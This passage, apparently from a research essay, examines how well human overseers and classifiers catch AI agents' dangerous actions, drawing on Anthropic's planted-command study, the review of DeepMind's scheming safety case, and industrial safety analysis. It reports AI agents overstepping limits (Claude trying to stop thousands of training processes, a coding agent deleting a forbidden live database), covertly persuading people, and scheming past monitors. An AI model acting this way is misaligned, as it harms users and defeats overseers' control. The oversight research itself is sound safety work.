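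An approval rate doesn't measure how often users make errors, so a high one doesn't show that they are careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of them dangerous. One user rejects 30 requests, including all five dangerous ones. Another rejects 30 harmless requests, perhaps because she would have done the job differently, and approves the five dangerous ones. Both users approve 97% of requests, so someone has to know which requests were dangerous to tell the two users apart.

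Anthropic got around this by planting a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company for a coding study and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. At one point in each session, it changed the text of a permission request to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would have run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its auto mode classifier, a program that reviews an agent's actions in place of the user, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

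| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The classifier and the tester both missed the danger in 110 cases, or 10.4%. Multiplying their separate error rates gives 9.5%, and the correlation between their errors is only about 0.09, so the multiplication nearly works here. But the tester still adds very little, because low correlation helps only if the second barrier is reasonably good. The classifier alone missed 116 commands, and adding a tester would have reduced that only to 110.

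These testers may have been less careful than real users, because they were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption. But the planted commands were obviously dangerous, and subtle ones would be harder to spot. The comparison also favors the classifier, because people designed the dangerous commands, so the experiment could not reveal mistakes that an agent and the model checking it would both make. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from one family share blind spots, so their joint miss rate approaches that of one model alone.

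Fatigue seems to have made testers worse at catching dangerous commands. They rejected about 17% of them early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Even 17% is low, so shorter sessions would not have made these testers a strong barrier.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode, perhaps according to the task. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

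Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work, but only 3% of single actions. They may read plans more carefully, or they may find more in them to disagree with. The rejection rates don't show which explanation is right.

Many sessions have no approval step. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a Decoder article on an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that this share grows with experience. Before crediting a user with checking every action, an analyst has to find out whether the user has switched the checks off.

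Developers' own accounts agree with these records. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not. They may have been heavier users, who hear about more incidents and also face more approval requests.

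Careful code review cannot make up for this, because a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the finished code. An analyst who used these developers' error rate in code review as their error rate in approving commands would repeat the mistake of using routine tests to predict how operators behave in an accident.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some decided whether to approve each action, some left the review to a model, and some wrote rules in advance about which consequences they would accept. The rules blocked less overreach than either of the other methods, and people had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

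### More output than people can review

An AI system that makes fewer mistakes per item can still increase the number of mistakes that get past its overseers if it produces enough items. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that has to review three times as many applications because of AI, while better screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals rise by half, since 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

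This assumes that reviewers can look at each of the extra applications as carefully as before. Suppose instead that a software team has time to read 100 changes a day properly, and catches 80% of the faulty ones when it does. It skims the rest and catches 10%. An agent then triples the team's output and halves the share of faulty changes from 4% to 2%:

| | Before the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
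| Changes per day | 100 | 300 |
| Faulty changes | 4 | 6 |
| Faulty changes missed in careful reading | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Faulty changes missed in skimming | 0 | 3.6 |
| **Total missed** | **0.8** | **4** |

Five times as many faults get through, even though each change is half as likely to be faulty. Nearly all the increase comes from reviewers having too little time to read the changes. They are as skilled as before, but their average miss rate has risen from 20% to 67%.

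Some evidence suggests that people review AI-assisted code less. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which teams accepted AI-assisted changes faster than changes written only by people, and recorded fewer comments and reviews on them. Some of the AI-assisted changes may have been simpler, so the reviewers were not necessarily careless.

Most of the developers who answered Wu and colleagues said agents reduced their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding. In an earlier study that Wu and colleagues cite, programmers spent about a fifth of their time verifying suggestions from GitHub Copilot, a simpler tool that completes code as people type. A manager who counts only the time an agent saves may not leave anyone enough time to check its work.

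Halving an AI's error rate may raise the share of its errors that the overseer misses, because people are worse at spotting rare targets.

### How an AI differs from a control room

Most of a plant's instruments measure the plant itself, but the relief-valve light at Three Mile Island showed only the command sent to the valve. An AI agent's permission requests have the same weakness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that they show a command rather than its effect on the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

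That study traced 105 of 290 problem reports partly to user review. In 80 of them users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request had given them too little information (some reports involved both). Like accident reports from power plants, these reports leave out the times a user stopped a bad command, so the figures do not give users' failure rate. Users failed in two different ways, and only automatic approval has much to do with carelessness.

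Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that people understood agents mainly through what they could observe, such as outputs, logs and the agent's written reasoning, and were less sure what happened out of view. An overseer who relies on an agent's own summary of its work is relying on information that the agent controls.

Speed is another difference, because nobody can approve software actions one at a time when there are thousands per second. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that predates current AI systems. In 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, or about 1,500 per second, and the firm lost over $460 million. A human could have helped only by switching the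 software off or by stopping the faulty update beforehand.

A single approval can also cover many actions. During a long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes on about 2,000 groups of running programs and to delete others, which would have shut down hundreds of processors in the middle of training jobs. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. If a user had been approving actions by hand, one hasty click might have let the commands run.

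Copies of the same AI model are likely to repeat the same mistake. Two reactor crews may make the same error because they had the same training, but thousands of copies of an AI run on exactly the same software. The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, another of the reviewers' examples, crashed 8.5 million Windows computers through one shared fault.

Repetition has one advantage, which is that more people have a chance to notice the mistake. Suppose 20 users each receive the same dangerous request and each has a 13.6% chance of rejecting it, as the testers did. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one rejects it is

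1 − 0.864²⁰ = 0.95

One alert user could protect everyone else, but only by quickly reporting the problem to someone who can stop the other copies. If the request looks equally harmless to all 20 users, their errors will not be independent, and the true chance that at least one of them notices the problem will be lower.

Finally, an AI system can persuade. A stuck gauge may also mislead an operator, but an AI system can produce a new argument when the operator becomes suspicious. Google DeepMind tested whether its models could influence people's decisions without the people noticing, and according to Barrett and colleagues the models succeeded 35% to 56% of the time. The reviewers thought the test measured stealth poorly, because time pressure or ordinary persuasion might explain the results, but the rate matters more than the explanation to someone who has to rely on an overseer.

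### The review of DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind relied on human oversight in a 2025 safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerned scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, during use of the model inside the company.

DeepMind reasoned that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do. An AI under comparable oversight would therefore need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and to understand its own situation. DeepMind then tested the model and concluded that it lacked these abilities. This result is reassuring only if the oversight works, because a model would not need stealth to get past overseers who miss even clumsy attempts.

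Barrett and five colleagues spent about four person-months reviewing DeepMind's published case and concluded that its reliance on human oversight was unjustified. They objected that DeepMind had not explained how the oversight would work in practice, such as who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene and who has authority to shut the model down. They also thought DeepMind had asserted but not shown that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm. At Knight Capital and CrowdStrike, harmful changes got past normal controls although nobody was hiding anything.

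The reviewers also argued that an AI is a poor match for a human employee because it works faster and on a larger scale, many copies may fail in the same way, and it can produce more than people can read. Its overseers may suffer from automation bias, too many alerts or time pressure. If AI systems help write the software that monitors AI systems, the monitoring is no longer an independent barrier.

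DeepMind could comment on a draft of the review. In the safety case, it had already anticipated some of the objections, acknowledging that large volumes of AI-written code could weaken human review and that companies have economic reasons to oversee AI less strictly than employees. It still expected the case to hold in the near future. Barrett and colleagues were not satisfied, because DeepMind had neither estimated these risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

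The reviewers did not measure how often DeepMind's overseers would fail, so they have not shown that the oversight was inadequate. But a safety case has to give positive reasons for confidence, and the reviewers found little more than an analogy with employees to support the oversight. They said the gaps in the case reflected the state of the field. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had meant it as exploratory research. This matters because a decision to deploy a model needs an estimate of how well the oversight works, while an exploratory paper can reasonably leave the oversight vague.

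Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) write in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that an organisation may keep a human reviewer in the process even if the reviewer lacks the time, evidence or authority to challenge the AI. On an event tree, that reviewer would look the same as an effective one.

### Grounds for optimism

Pairing a person with an AI system does have an advantage over pairing two copies of the same model, because people and AI systems learn differently and should often make different mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) defends human review of AI-written software on these grounds. It points to tiny changes in an image that reliably fool AI classifiers but influence people only slightly, and only when people have very little time to look. It claims only that the errors of people and models should be less correlated than those of two models, not that they are independent.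 The image experiment by Tan and colleagues supports this, since correlations between people and models were less than half those between models.

Combining human and AI judgment can also work in practice. Radpour cites a medical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. CORA similarly reduced the physicians' error rate from 29% to 17%. These gains came from people with an AI adviser, so a safety analyst cannot use them to estimate how well a person would catch the errors of an AI that acts by itself. They do show that people can use a fallible system without always following it.

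The better reason for optimism is that people can undo many of an agent's actions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that most agent actions are low-risk and reversible, and that only a tiny fraction have irreversible consequences. A user who wrongly approves a reversible change has another chance to catch the mistake when the program stops working or a file is missing. By then the effects are visible, whereas the permission request showed only a command. The Halden crews recovered from their first failure in much the same way, when flat readings revealed that the gauges were faulty.

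Suppose an agent attempts 100 harmful actions, five of them irreversible. A user stops 13.6% of both kinds, and later checks find and reverse 90% of the reversible harm that gets through:

| | Attempted | Approved by mistake | Lasting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | 95 | 82 | 8.2 |
| Irreversible | 5 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| All | 100 | 86.4 | 12.5 |

Lasting harm follows only one attempt in eight, although the user approved 86% of them. The irreversible actions are 5% of the attempts but cause about a third of the lasting harm, so a user with limited attention should spend it on those. An agent that asked for permission only before irreversible actions would also ask much less often, which might slow the decline that Anthropic saw in long sessions. (It would have to recognise which actions are irreversible, and it might sometimes be wrong.)

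When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents with clear limits, visible actions or a way to undo those actions. But someone has to notice a harmful action in time to undo it, and some harms spread. If an agent copies a password to a public website, deleting the page does not make the password secret again, and the owner has to change it before someone else uses it.

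## How can human oversight earn credit in a safety argument?

Companies that run chemical plants and fuel depots usually assume that an operator's response to an alarm fails one time in ten, provided it meets certain conditions, and they rarely claim a lower failure rate. This rule is part of layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a simplified form of risk assessment. The analyst estimates how often one initiating event happens, multiplies that frequency by the failure probability of each protection layer that could stop it from causing an accident, and compares the result with a target frequency for the accident. Most of the figures are powers of ten.

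The simplest form of LOPA gives no credit to a layer that shares anything important with the initiating event or another layer. It has no formulas for partial dependence like those in THERP.

### When an alarm response counts as a layer

According to *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, a British guide from 2009, a protection layer has to detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time, without help from any other layer. An alarm is therefore only part of a layer; the other parts are a sensor, the operator, and the valve or pump the operator uses. The company has to keep testing the whole layer, including the operator's part.

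If an operator's own mistake started the event, the simplest approach is to give no credit for their response to a later alarm. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) explain in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* that whatever caused the first mistake, such as fatigue or faulty instructions, may still be there when the alarm sounds. An analyst can claim that operators sometimes catch their own errors, but the British guide asks for a detailed specialist study to support this.

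The operator also needs enough time. Bridges and colleagues, who work for a safety consultancy, usually allow the operator no more than half the time the process takes to get out of control. They want this allowance to be more than ten minutes if the operator has to go out into the plant, and more than five if the operator can do everything from the control room. The analyst adds up the time to notice the problem, decide what to do and do it. For the decision, the consultants assume ten minutes in a complicated unit and five in a simple one.

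Suppose a tank will overflow 30 minutes after its alarm sounds, and the operator may use half of that time, 15 minutes, to respond. Noticing the alarm takes one minute and closing a valve takes five. If deciding what to do takes five minutes, the total is 11 minutes and the response can earn credit, but if it takes ten, the total is 16 and the company needs a faster response or an automatic valve.

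LOPA gives no credit for an operator response that requires diagnosing a fault nobody has seen before, so the kind of improvisation that saved Browns Ferry wouldn't count.

The usual failure probability of 0.1 covers the whole protection layer, including the sensor and the valve as well as the operator. Under the British version of the international standard for automatic safety systems, a company that claims a lower figure must build and assess the alarm as a formal safety system, and separately estimate how often operators will fail to observe, diagnose, plan and act. Even then, the British guide supports an industry recommendation against claiming a failure probability below 0.01 for any system that includes an operator's response. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* (2010) describes a tool for judging whether a response can be credited with a tenfold reduction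 in risk, and treats a hundredfold reduction as beyond its scope.

The 0.1 is mostly a convention, and it can be too generous. Under the guide, analysts should consider a higher figure if operators will be short of time. Bridges and colleagues write that companies with excellent working conditions can approach an error rate of about one in ten, or slightly better, when diagnosing and responding to a critical alarm, which would make 0.1 a figure for very good plants.

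### How a shared sensor removes the credit

Suppose a petrol tank can start to overfill because the valve that should stop the flow sticks open or because the level gauge sticks, and each happens about once in ten years. When a high-level alarm sounds, the operator should shut off the pump. A separate automatic switch, which fails one time in 100, also stops the flow. These figures are invented.

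If the alarm takes its reading from the same gauge, it works when the valve sticks but stays silent when the gauge does:

| Initiating event | Times per year | Operator fails | Automatic switch fails | Overflows per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve sticks open | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Gauge sticks | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| **Total** | | | | **0.0011** |

An analyst who credited the operator in both rows would calculate 0.0002 overflows per year, or one in 5,000 years, when the real figure is about one in 900 years. If the alarm had a second sensor, the analyst could credit the operator in both rows, even though the operator would be no different.

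This happened at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, on December 11, 2005. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the regulators' account of the causes, reports that at 3:05 a.m. the gauge on a petrol tank stuck while the tank was filling. The tank's three level alarms all took their readings from that gauge, so none sounded. Control room staff were used to relying on alarms, and the supervisor did not realise the tank was close to overflowing.

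The tank also had an independent switch that should have stopped the flow. It needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, but the installers thought the padlock was only to prevent tampering and had not fitted it. Petrol began to spill at 5:37, and the vapour exploded soon after 6:00. More than 40 people were injured.

An analyst who counted the three alarms as three layers, each with a failure probability of 0.1, would have calculated a one in 1,000 chance that all three would fail. With the gauge stuck, that probability was 1. The supervisor had two and a half hours to act, far more than LOPA requires, but received no signal that action was needed.

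### What a run of successes proves

LOPA's standard operator failure probability of 0.1 is an assumption until someone tests the operators. Bridges and colleagues describe drills at three chemical companies. In each drill, a supervisor gave an operator a card describing an alarm and timed the response. The companies ran five to 12 drills for each of 12 alarms, and operators succeeded every time, usually with several minutes to spare.

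If an operator's true failure probability is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians take the 95% upper bound to be the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%. For large *n*, that gives

upper bound ≈ 3/*n*

This rule of three shows how many trials a claim needs:

| Claimed failure probability | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
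|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 30 | about 46 |
| 0.01 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 0.001 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |

Twelve successes in 12 drills are compatible with a failure probability as high as 0.22, and five successes in five drills with a probability as high as 0.45. The drills therefore do not show that the failure probability for any single alarm is as low as 0.1. Combining all 98 drills gives an upper bound of 0.03, but that bound is valid only if the alarms and operators are similar enough to be grouped together.

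The drills also did not test whether operators would notice the alarm among a hundred others, because the card told them which one had gone off. Bridges and colleagues acknowledge this. But the figure of 0.1 is supposed to include the chance of missing the alarm, which is highest in an alarm flood like the one at Milford Haven.

Good overseers can easily fail a strict test. Someone who misses one fault in 200 is good enough to support a claimed failure probability of 0.01, but has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without a miss. An organisation that plans to prove such a claim should expect some misses and allow for more than 300 trials. At one trial a week, 300 trials take almost six years.

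Combining results from many overseers can speed up testing, but the combined figure may hide one person who misses far more than the rest. Reusing the same few faults causes a similar problem, because three hundred trials with ten faults give good evidence about those ten but little about others that might occur.

### Planting faults without warning

Airports avoid the main weakness of the card drills by testing screeners during normal work, using fake weapons added to the X-ray images of bags. Screeners press a button when they spot something suspicious, and the X-ray machine immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, they check the bag again without it. The machine records every hit and miss.

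*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The machines added a threat to 2.9% of bags. The researchers found that about 100 tests per screener gave scores with a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners. Experts recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a score affects someone's job. By the formula the researchers used, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 tests per screener, and reaching 0.9 would take about 390.

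A consistent score could still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at spotting artificial images. So Buser and colleagues compared the scores with the results of covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did well on the artificial threats were also more likely to find the real ones. (An earlier study had found a modest correlation in one set of data and none in another.)

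Planted threats make targets more common, which may itself improve the performance being measured. An airport that measured a low miss rate and then switched off the artificial images could no longer rely on the result. The same would be true of a company that tested the people who oversee its AI for a month and then stopped.

Supervisors of AI agents can use this method because software can show a harmful request without carrying it out. Anthropic did this with planted commands, and most testers approved them. Reactor operators need a simulator because jamming a real relief valve to test their response would be unsafe.

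The tests should also include harmless items, because otherwise an overseer who rejects everything will get a perfect score. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which includes harm from wrong interventions. Suppose an AI makes 20 harmful errors in 10,000 decisions. Its overseer catches 12 of them but also overrides some correct decisions and causes five new harms. That leaves 13 harms, so oversight has reduced harm by a factor of about 1.5, not the 2.5 implied by the overseer's 40% miss rate.

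### Why real faults may be harder to catch

Flaws in how an artificial threat is added to an X-ray image can make it easier to spot. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) studied 600 images from an airport where screeners missed 11.7% of the planted threats. In about one image in six, the threat looked out of place, for instance because it lay at a different angle from everything around it. The 83 screeners who searched the images for the study found badly aligned threats more easily. Without these flaws, the airport's miss rate would rise to an estimated 12.8%.

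The correction is small because most of the images looked realistic. The choice of faults may be a bigger problem for AI oversight, even if each fault looks real. People can plant only the faults they have thought of, and an AI's own mistakes may be concentrated in cases that its overseer also finds difficult.

Suppose half of an AI's tasks are easy and half are hard. The AI makes a mistake in 1% of the easy ones and 19% of the hard ones. Its overseer misses 2% of mistakes in easy tasks and 38% in hard ones. If testers plant faults equally in both kinds of task, the overseer will miss 20% of them. But 95% of the AI's own mistakes are in hard tasks, so the overseer misses

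0.95 × 0.38 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.36

or 36%. The planted faults understate the miss rate by almost half, although the overseer never saw the AI's answer before judging and nobody made the faults unrealistic.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes measuring this difference with a coincident-failure ratio, which is the checker's miss rate on the system's own flaws divided by its miss rate on independently planted flaws. In the example, the ratio is 0.36/0.20, or 1.8. A ratio of 1 means that the checker misses both kinds of flaw equally often, so planted flaws give an accurate estimate of its miss rate on the system's own. The paper also calls for a separate ratio for each type of flaw, and for new measurements whenever either side changes its model.

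The top of the fraction is the harder part to measure. An organisation needs a collection of the AI's real mistakes to show to overseers who haven't seen them. But it can collect only mistakes that somebody eventually found, so the collection leaves out those that nobody noticed, and the true ratio may be higher than the measured one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reports no experiment of its own, so it is not yet clear how well the measure works in practice.

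### Measures that keep the overseer independent

Many proposals for better oversight would have people record their own judgment before they see the machine's. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment in which this made people less likely to over-rely on an AI. But answering first did not stop the physicians who used CORA from giving up correct answers. The first answer protects against this only if it affects what happens next, for example if a clinic sends every disagreement to another doctor before anyone changes an answer. Under that rule, at least 30% of the decisions in the CORA trial would have needed another doctor's review, since the physician and CORA disagreed whenever only one of them was right.

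The evidence for separate information is stronger, because Buncefield and the Halden experiments show what happens without it. The British guide on fuel storage gives analysts a good test for any second check, which is to ask what would alert the checker to an error the first person missed. If both rely on the same wrong document, or if the first person tells the checker which valve to look at, the check adds no protection.

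The guide also points out that if a check is triggered only when a worker reports that a valve is open, a worker who forgets the valve will also fail to trigger the check. An AI agent that asks for approval only when it considers an action risky has the same weakness, because the user never sees the actions that the agent has wrongly classed as safe.

Other software can provide some independent information. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends conventional testing tools, which do not share a language model's assumptions, though each tool finds only the kinds of flaw it was built to find. A second AI model helps less reliably. In a 2026 experiment cited in the paper, coding agents wrote 48 versions of the same program. Taking the majority answer of three versions reduced average failures from about 387 to 131, but many versions failed on the same difficult parts of the specification.

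Practice without the aid has a plausible benefit, but it is hard to put a number on it. Bridges and colleagues give a formula for the effect of practice, in which *n* is the number of times a year that an operator handles a particular alarm, in drills or for real:

failure probability = 0.0008 × [(250/*n*)^0.6 + 0.4 × (*n*/1000)²]

Under good conditions, the formula gives a failure probability of 0.022 with yearly practice and 0.005 with monthly practice. The fourfold improvement seems reasonable, but the consultants do not publish the data behind the formula. An organisation could check the effect on its own staff by planting faults while the aid is switched off, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests.

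Limits on workload are common, but the best limit is uncertain. The European Union allows screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, but *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more planted threats after ten minutes. Their hit rate fell by only 2% at first, then fell faster. Anthropic's testers got much worse over a long session, so a time limit might matter more for people who approve an agent's actions than for screeners.

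Under a stricter limit, people would no longer approve every action. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* predicts that overseers with a lot to review will catch more if they carefully check a sample of actions and the system is limited to actions that are easy to reverse. Nobody has tested this prediction directly. Sampling can't prevent harm from an irreversible action outside the sample.

The most reliable measure is an automatic safe state that does not wait for a person. *Lessons from Buncefield*, in Process Engineering, reports that the investigators wanted independent, automatic systems to prevent overfilling, so that depots would not depend on someone answering an alarm. An AI system can similarly hold an irreversible action until someone approves it, and cancel the action if nobody answers. An overseer who is asleep then causes a delay but no damage. This does not protect against an overseer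 who approves the wrong action.

Physical or technical limits can deal with some of those cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes a coding agent that deleted a company's live database in 2025, although its user had forbidden any changes. The vendor responded by separating test data from live data, making it easier to restore deleted data, and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

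Automatic protection has drawbacks and faults too. Bridges and colleagues value human responses partly because a person can recognise a false alarm and avoid an unnecessary shutdown. Buncefield had an automatic switch, but it failed because a padlock was missing.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias.

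When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must generally confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. Like the AP600 calculations, this rule relies on a second checker, but two people who look at the same blurred photograph beside the same suggested match may well make the same error.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that already need safety approval.

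Article 14 requires effective oversight but doesn't set a maximum miss rate or require companies to plant faults. A company could train its overseers about automation bias and give them a stop button without ever finding out how often they catch a failure. Awareness alone did little to help the students in Skitka's flight simulation. Technical standards could define how to test whether oversight is effective.

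Rules for other jobs already demand more evidence. The EU requires extra training for airport screeners whose hit rate on planted threats falls below a threshold. Bridges and colleagues report that American reactor operators must take an annual test on abnormal procedures. An airport therefore has to know how often its screeners miss planted threats, but a company that uses AI to select job applicants will not need an equivalent figure for the people who oversee the AI.

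An older software standard, IEEE 1012, requires the people who verify a critical program to be technically, managerially and financially independent of its developers. This formal independence is not enough, because, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out, two organisations can meet all three conditions while using the same AI model, with the same blind spots.

AI developers' safety frameworks mostly describe which safeguards a model needs once it has certain capabilities, and none of the leading frameworks appears to require a measured miss rate for human overseers. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro did not include a measured miss rate, although Anthropic's experiment with planted commands shows that a developer can measure this rate.

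### Is a rough number better than none?

Critics of numerical estimates worry that a figure looks more certain than it is. Bridges and colleagues unintentionally provide an example. Under their checklist, an operator's response gets a failure probability of 0.1 with no calculation if the operator has at least 15 minutes, clear instructions and feedback, and does not need anyone else's help. They also offer a more detailed calculation, with multipliers for poor conditions. The values they describe as normal in the process industry include a factor of 20 for inaccurate or missing procedures and a factor of 2 for fatigue. An operator who practises once a year would then have a failure probability of

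0.022 × 20 × 2 = 0.88

so the same response could earn a tenfold reduction in risk by one method and nothing by the other.

Companies may also choose figures that give the answer they want. After Buncefield, Britain's Health and Safety Executive reviewed early LOPA studies of how depots prevented overfilling. According to the British guide, the review found that analysts had been too optimistic about human error, counted the benefit of human tasks twice, ignored common-cause failures and used data that the site's own experience did not support.

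But the regulator could find these mistakes because the analysts had written their assumptions down. If a depot had claimed only that its staff were experienced and vigilant, there would have been no double counting to find. Similarly, DeepMind's reviewers could say that the company had not justified its reliance on oversight, but they had no estimate to correct. The British guide asks analysts to record why they chose each value, so that an outsider can check it, and to test how much the result changes if those values are wrong.

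The strongest argument for using numbers is that they make it easier to tell an assumption from a measurement. "Operators fail one time in ten" sounds like a fact about operators, even if someone assumed it. A reviewer can more easily challenge "Operators made no mistakes in 98 drills, but we told them which alarm had sounded", because it includes the test conditions. A company can likewise state an upper limit on the failure rate, along with the number of tests, the types of fault and whether the overseers could see the machine's answer. A limit reported this way is less precise than a single figure but much harder to misuse.

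Some failures will remain outside any such limit, because people can plant only the faults they have imagined. For these failures, LOPA gives the operator no credit, even though an operator might well save the plant.
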